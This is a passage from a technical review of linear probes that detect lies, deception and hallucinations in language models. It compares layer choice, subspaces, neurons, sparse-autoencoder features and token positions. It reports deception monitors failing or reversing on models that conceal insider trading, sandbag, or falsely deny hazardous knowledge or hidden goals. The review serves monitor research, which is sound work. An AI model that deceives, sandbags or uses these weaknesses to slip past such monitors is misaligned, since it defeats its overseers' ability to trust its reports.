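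A builder can avoid the leak by choosing the layer on data that differs from both the training and the test data, for example by training on affirmative statements, choosing the layer on negated ones and testing on lies. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* did something similar when it adopted the choice of layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* to detect concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. This approach assumes that a layer that works after one change in the data will also work after another.

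### The earliest informative layer

Mallen and colleagues designed a rule to favour early layers without needing any examples of the model being wrong. It takes the first layer whose AUROC above 0.5 is at least 95% of the best layer's, using held-out examples of the same kind as the training data:

AUROC at the layer − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose the probes have these scores:

| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
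|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The best layer's AUROC is 0.47 above chance, so the cut-off is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.47 = 0.9465. Layer 12 falls below the cut-off and layer 16 meets it, so the rule picks layer 16. The plain validation rule would pick layer 24. Using layer 16 instead lowers AUROC on familiar data by 0.02, but may avoid layers where the model's upcoming answer interferes with the reading of its belief.

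The 95% figure is a matter of judgement. At 99%, the cut-off would be 0.9653 and the rule would pick layer 24. At 80%, it would be 0.876 and the rule would pick layer 12. Mallen and colleagues use the middle layer if no layer qualifies, but this can happen only if every layer scores below 0.5, because otherwise the best layer always meets the cut-off.

The rule works only if the belief becomes readable before any misleading signal does. Poulis and colleagues' probes for single facts were nearly perfect from layer 4, so the rule would stop there or earlier, among or before the layers where probes reversed on negated statements. In *Rift*, probes scored at least 0.965 at every layer, even when tested on a different subject, so the rule would stop at or near the first layer. But the paper warns that these probes may have detected the template used to produce the lies. The same problem arises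 in theory with the vault robber who tampers with the camera before stealing the diamond, because what people will believe is settled before what is true.

The rule can also stop too early if the new cases need more processing than the training cases, for example if the training cases involve counting two cities and the new ones involve counting five.

Better validation data would reduce both risks. If the held-out examples include negated statements and harder questions, an early layer that handles only simple facts should no longer reach the cut-off.

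Mallen and colleagues proposed the rule after seeing that middle layers transferred best in their experiments, so the encouraging results from those same experiments are not fully independent evidence for it. But they applied one rule to 96 models, which left little room to tailor it to any one of them.

For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the different rules lead to quite different choices:

| Rule | Layer | Basis |
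|---|---|---|
| Earliest informative layer, for single city facts | 4 or earlier | Scores from Poulis and colleagues |
| Largest variance ratio | 12 | *Probing the Geometry of Truth* |
| Highest validation score, for hallucinated answers | 14 | Lee and colleagues |
| Best transfer between kinds of truth | 15 | *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* |
| 70% of depth | 22 | 0.7 × 32, rounded |

### A sweep of 2,000 deception probes

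*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the choice of layer matters little. Its probes learn to predict which of two instructions the model received, such as to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. In each pair of training examples, the model gives the same factual statement after both instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the tokens read and the layer. They then used a variance decomposition, which splits the spread in the probes' scores into shares according to how much the average score changes with each design choice. They repeated the exercise on Llama 3.3 70B:

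| Design choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On this evidence, they fixed the layer at 20 and concentrated on improving the instructions.

The percentages make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is, because variance is measured in squared units. On Gemma, the instructions' share of the variance is 26 times the layer's, but the typical change in AUROC from the instructions is only about five times that from the layer (√26 ≈ 5.1). On Llama, it is about 3.5 times as large.

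The share of variance that a choice explains also depends on which options the researchers tried. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of instructions, including seven controls unrelated to deception and others ranging from white lies to forgery. But for Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, which lie about 48% to 74% of the way through its 42 layers.

How much of the variance in probe scores is due to layer can depend heavily on which layers are compared. Suppose, as a made-up example, that probes at layers 20, 25 and 31 average 0.70, 0.69 and 0.67, while changing the instructions moves scores with a standard deviation of 0.06. If nothing else affects the scores, layer explains about 4% of the variance. Adding layer 5, with an average of 0.50, raises that share to about 65%, even if the other three layers' scores stay the same.

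Real deception probes do get much worse in early layers. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes on Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes performed close to chance in early layers, best in the middle and slightly worse towards the end. The result from Natarajan and colleagues therefore supports a narrower claim, that the exact layer matters little as long as a deception probe is in the middle or late-middle part of the model.

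Even that does not hold for every kind of probe. In the experiment with allies and rivals, which also used a version of Gemma-2-9B, the abrupt fall to almost complete reversal came between layers 25 and 31. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes to tell two instructions apart, which may make this kind of reversal less likely.

They also scored the 2,000 probes on small samples from three datasets. In one of these, the model tries to convince a user of something, and the standard probe was already almost perfect (0.984). On questions where the model lies about well-known facts under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, and the best choice of instructions raised this to 0.697. The decomposition did not include those questions, so the layer could matter more there.

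### What current probes report

Hallucination studies often report how scores change with depth, and most find a broad peak. In *DRIFT*, scores declined only gradually after layer 20. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) tried the first layer, the last layer and three evenly spaced between them. The best layer varied with the model and task, but the intermediate layers were consistently among the best.

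*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) compared layers chosen by a published heuristic with a single random set of layers in the small model SmolLM2. The random set matched or beat the chosen one on precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of hallucinations caught) for all four detector designs. This suggests that the heuristic added little, though one random set is weak evidence that any layers will do.

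Researchers also commonly report only the score at the best layer, as *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) does in its main comparison. This score is too optimistic if they use the same examples to choose the layer and test the probe.

According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted in 2025 that small changes to a deception probe, such as using a different layer, could greatly change the share of lies it caught at a given cut-off. Natarajan and colleagues used the kind of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced.

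Probes on two layers can have nearly the same AUROC but catch quite different shares of lies at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of honest answers and of lies are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the builder sets the cut-off so that 1% of honest answers are flagged. If the averages are 2.5 apart, the AUROC is 0.961 and the probe catches 57% of lies. If another layer increases the gap to 2.8, the AUROC rises only to 0.976, but the probe catches 68%.

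How the cut-off is set can matter as much. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2025 result, they found that the released code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each whole answer by the average of its token scores. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues chose the layer for their own probes separately for each model. They searched for the combination of layer, classifier type and classifier settings that gave the best results on 3,000 validation examples. These examples used different questions and instructions from the test set, so the choice was not tuned to the test data. But they all came from models instructed to lie, and Cooney and colleagues also tested the probes on models trained to lie. On those models, the median AUROC of the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill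 and colleagues' method fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. They did not report scores by layer, so it is unclear whether a different layer would have prevented some of the drop.

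## Does it help to read only some directions within a layer?

Even a single layer gives a probe thousands of numbers to read, and many of them vary for reasons unrelated to what the model believes. In the earlier two-feature example, leaving out the shortcut kept the probe accurate when conditions changed. But real activations don't come divided into beliefs and shortcuts, so a builder has to find a way to separate them before leaving anything out.

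### Principal components

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much a set of activations varies along them. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The first principal component is the direction (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 1.8. The second is (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 0.2. The activation (3, 1) has a value of (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.8 along the first component and (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.4 along the second. A probe restricted to the first component reads only the 2.8.

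The calculation ignores the labels. If true and false statements differed only in how far the first number exceeds the second, the first component would contain none of that difference, although it accounts for 90% of the variance. A similar loss occurred when Lee and colleagues compared factual and hallucinated answers to TruthfulQA questions. A probe on the five directions of highest variance had an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.926 for five directions chosen using the labels and 0.940 for the full activation.

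### A search for components that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars used principal components to study why deception probes transfer badly. They trained probes on role-play scenarios that gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an opportunity to lie, and averaged the layer-15 activations over each response. They dropped the responses GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, which left 231, of which 172 were deceptive.

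The probes were also tested on three other datasets. In the first, which involves insider trading, the model plays a trader and decides whether to report that it used inside information. In the second, the model has already hidden its insider trading and is asked to confirm that it used no inside information. The third covers sandbagging, in which the model follows an instruction to underperform on some tasks. These datasets have weaknesses as tests of deception, but they differ enough from role-play to test whether the probes transfer.

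Probes with access to the full activation had an AUROC of 0.874 on the confirmation set but did much worse on the other two:

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
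| Trained on the target data, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the 100 highest-variance components of the role-play activations contained enough information to detect deception in both sets. The role-play probe had weighted those components incorrectly.

Yoo and Skapars then looked for a smaller set of components on which role-play training would find better weights. Their greedy search starts with no components. At each step, it tries adding each remaining component, trains a probe on the role-play labels and measures its AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. It keeps the component that raises the AUROC most and stops when no addition raises it by more than 0.001. The search fits the weights to the role-play data alone and uses the target labels only to choose which components the probe reads. To avoid inflating the score with components that helped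 only by chance, Yoo and Skapars chose the components on four-fifths of the target data and scored the probe on the rest, repeating this for each fifth.

On average, the search selected 15 components for the insider-trading report, 8 for the confirmation and 14 for sandbagging. The AUROC rose by 0.22 on the report and 0.23 on sandbagging, which brought both scores close to those of probes trained on the target data.

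### The choice of components

A probe on 15 components has far fewer weights than one on 4,096 numbers, so it might have transferred better only because it had less room to overfit. Yoo and Skapars tested this by choosing the same number of components in other ways. Probes on the highest-variance components matched probes on the components found by the search only on the confirmation set, where full access already worked well. They did far worse on the two harder sets, so having fewer directions does not fully explain the better transfer.

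Keeping only the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily didn't help either. The probe transferred about as well as it did with full access. These components were mostly different from the ones that transferred. The 15 heaviest included all of the first eight by variance, but only one of those the search chose for the insider-trading report, one for sandbagging and none for the confirmation.

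Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the target data worked well for the insider-trading report, but the resulting probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. This can happen when a component separates honest from deceptive responses in both the role-play data and the target data, but in opposite directions. The component ranks highly because the target probe gives it a large weight, but training on role-play then gives its weight the wrong sign. The greedy search can reject such a component because it tests each one with weights learned from role-play.

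The search also selected quite different components for each test set. The two insider-trading sets had no selected components in common, while the sandbagging set shared three with the insider-trading report set and two with the confirmation set. Several subsets may work about equally well, so a single subset could still work for all the test sets. But the results show only that a good subset exists for each one, and finding it required labelled examples of the deception the probe was supposed to detect.

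### Choosing components without target labels

Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components using only the role-play data and a language model's judgement. For each of the 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described how the two groups differed and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings for surface cues and task-specific phrasing. No component was rated above 6, and 19 were rated 6 in both runs.

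Probes on those 19 components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading report and 0.662 on sandbagging. For the report, this closed 78% of the gap between full access and the greedy search:

(0.881 − 0.706) / (0.929 − 0.706) ≈ 0.78

For sandbagging, it closed 25% of the gap. On both sets, the 19 components also did much better than the 19 with the highest variance, and they did better than the other 81 on all three test sets.

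The probe might transfer better between deception datasets by detecting evasive language rather than by reading the model's belief. Component 62, which received a 6, contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Component 86, also a 6, detects hedging and defensive, public-relations wording. Honest answers can contain denials and hedges too.

The ratings also missed some useful components. Component 9 received a 3 because it seemed to contrast talk of illness and time off work with talk of projects, but the greedy search had chosen it for both harder sets.

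The role-play probe relied so heavily on high-variance components that any set that mostly avoided them might have done better than full access. Yoo and Skapars could have tested this with random sets of 19 components, but did not. They acknowledge that they used one model and one source dataset, trained only linear probes, and ran no causal test, such as removing the chosen components while the model was running.

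The small training set may also matter. In the hallucination study, Lee and colleagues found that a probe on three label-guided directions outperformed one on the full activation with 200 or fewer labelled examples, but did worse with 500 or more. The role-play set's 231 examples are close to the range in which a probe on only a few directions can do better even on familiar data.

### Single attention heads

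Another way to narrow a probe's access is to read the output of only one of the parts that write to the residual stream. Each layer's attention part has several heads, which gather information from the text in parallel. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate linear probe on each attention head, using 5,918 true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate on held-out answers. That is high for a probe that reads only 128 numbers, though picking the best of 1,024 heads may have raised the score by a few points.

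Even within one head, a single direction did not capture all the information about truth. Li and colleagues trained a second probe at right angles to the first, and it still beat chance. They also shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes along their truth directions while the model was answering. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. The chosen heads therefore affected the model's answers, and evidence of this kind is missing for the principal components. The improvement was smaller on three benchmarks with other kinds of question.

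### A few neurons

A neuron is a single hidden unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed sparse probing, which limits a linear probe to a small number of neurons. They found that some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to only one kind of context, but cautioned that this was very hard to prove. *H-Neurons* (2025) applied a sparse probe to hallucinations. In six models, the probe typically needed fewer than one neuron in 1,000 and also worked on subjects outside its training data.

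Such probes usually find their neurons by adding a penalty on the size of the weights:

training loss = error on the labels + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

This L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. But if two neurons always have the same activation, the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights, and the penalty is the same whether the weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). When two neurons are nearly identical, small random variations in the data can therefore determine which one the probe keeps. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, so it is lowest for (0.5, 0.5), where both neurons share the weight equally.

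Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested how much this matters in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They asked each question ten times and kept only the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Their sparse probes kept no more than ten neurons each, with these AUROCs:

| Trained on | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Web questions |
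|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Web questions | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

All the probes transferred to some extent, but the one that was most accurate on its own kind of question was least accurate on the others. Reading very few neurons did not ensure good transfer, and in-distribution accuracy predicted it poorly.

The choice of neurons was also unstable. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled training data, two runs shared, on average, between 45% and 69% of the neurons that either run chose. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had left out. None was selected for all three kinds of question.

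Silencing the nine neurons from one trivia run lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The chosen neurons had a measurable effect on the answers, but random ones caused a drop more than half as large.

Selecting individual numbers from the residual stream is similarly unstable. Lee and colleagues split their hallucination data in five ways and ranked the numbers each time. Only four numbers made the top 20 in all five rankings. A probe on the best 200 numbers reached an AUROC of 0.933, close to the 0.950 for all of them, but even 100 random numbers gave 0.840. The information was so widely spread that a probe could read it from many different selections.

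An unstable selection of neurons can still make a good detector, because correlated neurons can replace one another. But the instability undermines the case for restricting access to exclude shortcuts. If the probe's neurons have close substitutes throughout the model, leaving out the rest gives little evidence of which feature the probe has learned to detect.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Principal components, heads and neurons need not correspond to single concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to find directions that do. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation h from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

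h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector and each d is a direction in the dictionary. The f values, called features, are mostly zero for any one text. If "lying" and "formal tone" were separate features, a probe could read one without the other.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They then added these probes to a set of five ordinary methods and used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset. Average test performance was slightly lower than when they picked from the five ordinary methods alone. Adding the probes also didn't help when there were fewer labels or the classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison,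 the feature probes did no better when some of the labels were wrong.

Feature probes also often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on eight datasets with altered test data, such as text translated into another language. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance, much as Yoo and Skapars later did with principal components. On two of the three tasks they examined, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the change in data had lowered it. The third task seemed to need all eight features.

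One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. It did not respond to the French phrase. A probe that read only that feature would have had a convincing description and no obvious shortcut, even though the feature detected less than its description implied.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary activations at detecting lies. The paper compared probes trained on each, using the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. Across four kinds of lie, logistic regression had an average AUROC of about 0.50 on the activations and 0.48 on the features. Both probes were close to chance, so this is weak evidence about how features compare in a working lie detector.

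The same study tested a probe that reads only two directions, one for truth and one for polarity, in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. When the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, logistic regression at the deeper of two layers had an AUROC of 0.13, so it usually scored lies as more honest than truthful answers. The two-direction probe had an AUROC of 0.15, so restricting the directions barely reduced the reversal.

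*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that the problem may lie in how sparse autoencoders read their features. In a toy example, the training data combined concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data combined 1 with 3. Even autoencoders trained with the correct answers failed on the new combination. Sparse coding, which runs a new search for each activation to find the few directions that best explain it, recovered all three concepts. If the same holds in language models, an autoencoder could have the right directions in its dictionary but incorrectly identify which of them are present.

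### Difference-in-means

Difference-in-means can read every number in the activation, but it sets each number's weight to the gap between the two groups' averages for that number. A number with the same average in both groups gets a weight of zero, even if it could help cancel noise.

This can be an advantage when the noise changes. In the earlier example of an activation (t + f, f), with t for truth and f for formality, logistic regression subtracts out formality, while difference-in-means reads only the first number. Now suppose that formality stops affecting the first number in new texts, so the activation becomes (t, f). Logistic regression still subtracts f, but this now adds noise:

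| Activation | Logistic regression | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| (t + f, f), as in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| (t, f) | 0.92 | 1.00 |

However, difference-in-means does not exclude shortcuts. If a shortcut differs between the average true and false statements, it becomes part of the probe's direction.

In Mallen and colleagues' experiments with Alice and Bob, which probing method transferred better depended on what changed between training and testing. When they moved probes from Alice's prompts to Bob's, logistic regression recovered 81% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, compared with 76% for difference-in-means. Difference-in-means transferred better from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones.

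With both changes at once, the two methods performed about equally well on average. Difference-in-means did better on all five kinds of arithmetic, including addition (87% against 74%), while logistic regression did better on questions about hemispheres, science, the sentiment of reviews and whether one sentence implies another. For arithmetic, "hard" mostly meant larger numbers. Difference-in-means may have done better there because larger numbers change the background variation that logistic regression has learned to cancel, while the average difference between correct and incorrect sums stays more stable.

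Mallen and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons why difference-in-means might transfer well. One is that its direction is always within 90 degrees of any probe that gives true statements a higher average score. If w is such a probe, then:

w · (average true − average false) > 0

If true statements score higher on the model's belief direction in the probe's training data, the difference-in-means direction must point at least partly the same way. But this guarantee is weak, because it applies equally to any shortcut on which true statements score higher.

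The other reason concerns causes. If someone wants to change a concept by adding a vector to the activations but doesn't know which direction the model uses for it, difference-in-means is in a certain sense the safest choice. Features that cause an outcome may also remain reliable when conditions change. To test whether the models used the probes' directions, Mallen and colleagues flipped each activation's component along a probe's direction w, scaled to length 1:

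h′ = h − 2((h − average) · w) w

Flipping the difference-in-means direction changed the models' answers much more than flipping the logistic regression direction. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where difference-in-means transferred best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the remaining layers may have handled the altered activations badly, which would make the test less informative for the middle layers.

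Other studies are less favourable to difference-in-means. Moustafa and colleagues found it among the weakest methods they tested, with an average AUROC of about 0.36 at the deeper layer of the Mistral model, compared with 0.46 for logistic regression. On hallucinations, Lee and colleagues found that it reached 0.834 on familiar data, while regularised logistic regression reached 0.952.

Lee and colleagues also found that removing the difference-in-means direction reduced detection to chance (0.499). A result near chance was almost unavoidable, because removing that direction makes the two groups' averages equal, and every linear probe then gives both groups the same average score. The result therefore does not show that the model keeps its knowledge of truth in that one direction.

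The direction also changed across datasets. Directions from two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different topics had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Directions from different datasets averaged about 0.12. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues took the direction from prewritten answers to TruthfulQA questions and used it on answers the model had generated, which gave an AUROC of 0.477.

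## Does it matter which words of the text a probe reads?

A model sometimes reveals that it is about to lie, for example by writing "I'll get this one wrong on purpose" before choosing an answer. A probe that reads those tokens can flag the lie by detecting the words, but so could a text filter with no access to the model's activations. A probe that relies on such words is in effect a text classifier, and it will miss a model that lies without announcing it. Hiding the revealing tokens from the probe is meant to prevent only this shortcut.

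A builder can hide tokens from a probe by skipping their positions, or by deleting the words and running the model again. Skipping hides less, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the text continues "The answer is B", the activation at "B" may still contain a trace of the hidden announcement. Deleting the words removes that trace, but the model then processes a different text.

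### Cutting the statement short

Natarajan and colleagues discard the last five tokens of the factual statement that follows each honest or deceptive instruction, so the probe reads "The blue whale is the" and stops before "largest".

At that point the text contains no claim yet, so the probe can't learn to detect whether the claim is true. The words it reads are also identical in both classes, so it has to learn the only remaining difference, which is how the instruction affects the model's processing of those words.

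Natarajan and colleagues interpret this influence as an intent to deceive. But the activation at "whale" may also contain information about the word "deceptive" in the instruction, or about playing a character, and truncation removes neither. Their standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model playing a company spokesperson, which was told to protect Boeing's reputation even if that meant omitting information. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* reports that a similar probe responded far less to ordinary answers unrelated to deception, and suggests that the probe may partly detect text related to deception.

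Von Klinski and colleagues tested how much such probes depend on the instruction. In their original data, truthful answers followed a prompt to be a helpful assistant and false ones followed a prompt to be something else, such as a conspiracy theorist, so the prompt alone predicted the label. They then placed both kinds of answer after the conspiracy theorist's prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of a probe trained on truncated statements fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of a probe trained on true and false answers to identical prompts fell only from 0.906 to 0.901.

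However, swapping in the conspiracy theorist's prompt also makes the false answer the more probable one and the one that follows instructions. The drop therefore shows that the first probe relied on something other than truth, but not which of these features it used.

In Natarajan and colleagues' sweep, the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in one model and 0.3% in the other. The five options were the first five tokens of the response, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and only the chat-format tokens. The instruction can influence the activations at all of these positions, which may be why the choice made so little difference. The result is weak evidence about probes that have to read the claim itself.

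### Deleting the telling text

Boxo and colleagues removed revealing clues from the text and retested their probes. According to *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different …* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, they found that probes could come to rely on such clues and did significantly worse without them.

A drop of this kind shows that the probe used the deleted text, directly or through later activations, but not whether the text was a shortcut or the source of the belief. For example, a model might lie about test failures that a tool reported. Deleting the tool's report removes the clue that exposes the lie, but it also removes the model's only reason to believe that the tests failed. Even a probe that read beliefs perfectly should then stop flagging the answer. Deleting a sentence like "I'll hide this from the user" is a fairer test, because the model still has the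 report.

Training a second probe on the edited text can help distinguish between the explanations. If it succeeds where the first one failed, the label was still readable and the first probe had relied on the deleted words, though the second may have found another shortcut instead of the belief. If it also fails, the belief may be gone, or the probe may be unable to read it.

The same post describes a small experiment that shows how much the result can depend on the positions read. It trained probes on role-play and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses, some of them deliberately wrong. It then replaced each response, including any reasoning, with the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is" and the chosen answer. The AUROCs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were:

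| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

Deleting the reasoning improved the whole-response probe by removing most of its reversal, so something in the original wording had caused much of the error. The same edit made the other probe worse, which is harder to interpret. The responses came from an existing dataset rather than from this small model, so the deleted reasoning may have contained much of the evidence that an answer was deliberately wrong. Neither probe beat chance on the fixed sentence, so the experiment gives no evidence that a belief signal survived the edit. A score based only on which dataset a question came from reached 0.946, so a probe could also score well by identifying the dataset.

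Hollinsworth and colleagues provide better evidence that probes can work without reading revealing text. In their test with hints that pointed to a different exam answer, they removed the model's written reasoning before recording the activations. Their most complex probe still scored close to the maximum on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. Keeping the reasoning raised every score on the two model families where they tried it. That gain may have come from the text, because the reasoning could mention the hint.

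### Last token, average or weighted average

Outside such tests, the best position to read depends on where the relevant information is. Suppose an answer has 16 tokens, and the probe's reading at each one has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If only one token carries information about the belief, and its reading averages +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, a probe that reads that token has an AUROC of 0.92. Averaging all 16 readings divides the gap between true and false answers by 16 but the noise by only 4, so the AUROC falls to 0.64. If instead every token carries some of the information, with readings that average +0.25 for true answers and −0.25 for false ones, reading one token gives an AUROC of 0.64 and averaging all 16 gives 0.92.

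An attention probe tries to learn where to look. It gives the activation h_t at each position t a weight, then adds up the weighted readings:

weight_t = e^(q · h_t + p t) / (sum of the same expression over all positions)

score = sum over all positions of weight_t × (v · h_t)

The probe learns q, which determines what kinds of activation get a large weight; p, which gives more weight to early or late positions; and v, which serves as the linear probe's weights. Equal weights across positions give a plain average, and putting all the weight on the last position gives a last-token probe.

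The research group EleutherAI compared averaging, last-token probes and attention probes on two small Gemma models. Averaging generally beat the last token on eleven datasets covering subjects such as news topics, customer requests and jailbreaks, but generally did worse on a second collection of datasets. Attention probes with eight sets of weights mostly outperformed averaging on the first group, but were not clearly better than last-token probes on the second. A last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe, so having more positions to choose from did not ensure that training found the best one.

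None of these tasks was about a model's beliefs, so the results don't show which method suits a belief probe. But they suggest that builders should compare methods on the kind of text the probe will read. The learned weights can also reveal a shortcut the probe may be using. On a dataset of short biographies, for example, EleutherAI's probe gave large weights to words related to gender.

### The words that make an answer right or wrong

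Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in a few tokens. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the word that matters is "Hartford". They define the exact answer as the tokens whose change would alter whether the response is correct, and use a language model to locate them. They chose the best layer separately for each position, with these AUROCs for two of the tasks:

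| Position read | Trivia, Mistral-7B | Maths, Mistral-7B | Trivia, Llama-3-8B | Maths, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Probes worked best in every case when they read the exact answer, though the advantage was slight for Llama on trivia. Someone who reads the last token instead could therefore underestimate what the model represents.

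The probe in the first row reads the activation at the end of the question, before the model has written an answer, so it can't be reading whether that answer is true. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the activation there represents the model's general ability to answer the question. A probe can thus reach 0.76 by separating easy questions from hard ones, and a belief probe at a later position could use the same shortcut.

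Reading the exact answer also gives a probe a shortcut, because the activation there contains the identity of the word, as with Marks and Tegmark's statements ending in "China". If some answers are usually wrong in the training data, the probe can learn to recognise those words. Many lies also have no single token that contains the answer. For example, when a model denies having a hidden goal, the whole sentence is false.

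### Ending every text with the same words

Someone building a probe can avoid searching for the right word by adding the same ending to every text and reading the activation there. The words at the reading position are then the same for lies and honest answers, so the probe can't use those words to tell the two apart.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters. Last-token probes trained on statements worked well on short conversations that ended in a lie, but transferred very poorly when small talk followed the lie. Adding a closing phrase that asked the model to judge the conversation for truth and lies greatly improved transfer from the short conversations to the long ones, but slightly lowered accuracy among some of the short ones.

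As a control, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used a phrase that asked the model to count letters. It helped less than the phrase that asked about truth, but more than no phrase. Part of the benefit therefore came from making the endings alike, and part from asking about truth. They also subtracted the average activation for each conversation format and topic, which a monitor could not do for a single new conversation.

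Similar work on malicious requests suggests that the wording may matter less than the kind of task. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) found that an ending that asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify a request as malicious or benign raised a probe's AUROC by 3.8 points on unfamiliar datasets. An ending that asked for a choice between the meaningless classes "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6 points, while an unrelated fact about the ocean made almost no difference. A gain from a question about truth therefore doesn't prove that the question made the model consider truth specifically.

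The marker that ends the assistant's turn is another fixed position a probe can read. Von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on the final token of bare statements and another on this marker, with the same statements placed inside a chat. On answers from role-playing models, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.628 and the second had 0.899. The probes differed in both position and format, so the marker may not account for all of the improvement.

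Many lie detectors use a follow-up question as the ending, such as "Did you respond truthfully?". Hollinsworth and colleagues insert the answer themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.", and subtract one probe score from the other:

contrast score = score after "Yes." − score after "No."

Suppose higher scores mean "false", and after a lie the probe scores "Yes." at 3 and "No." at 1. The contrast score is 3 - 1 = 2. If a suspicious-sounding topic adds 4 to both scores, they become 7 and 5, and the contrast score is still 2. The subtraction cancels anything in the conversation that shifts both scores equally.

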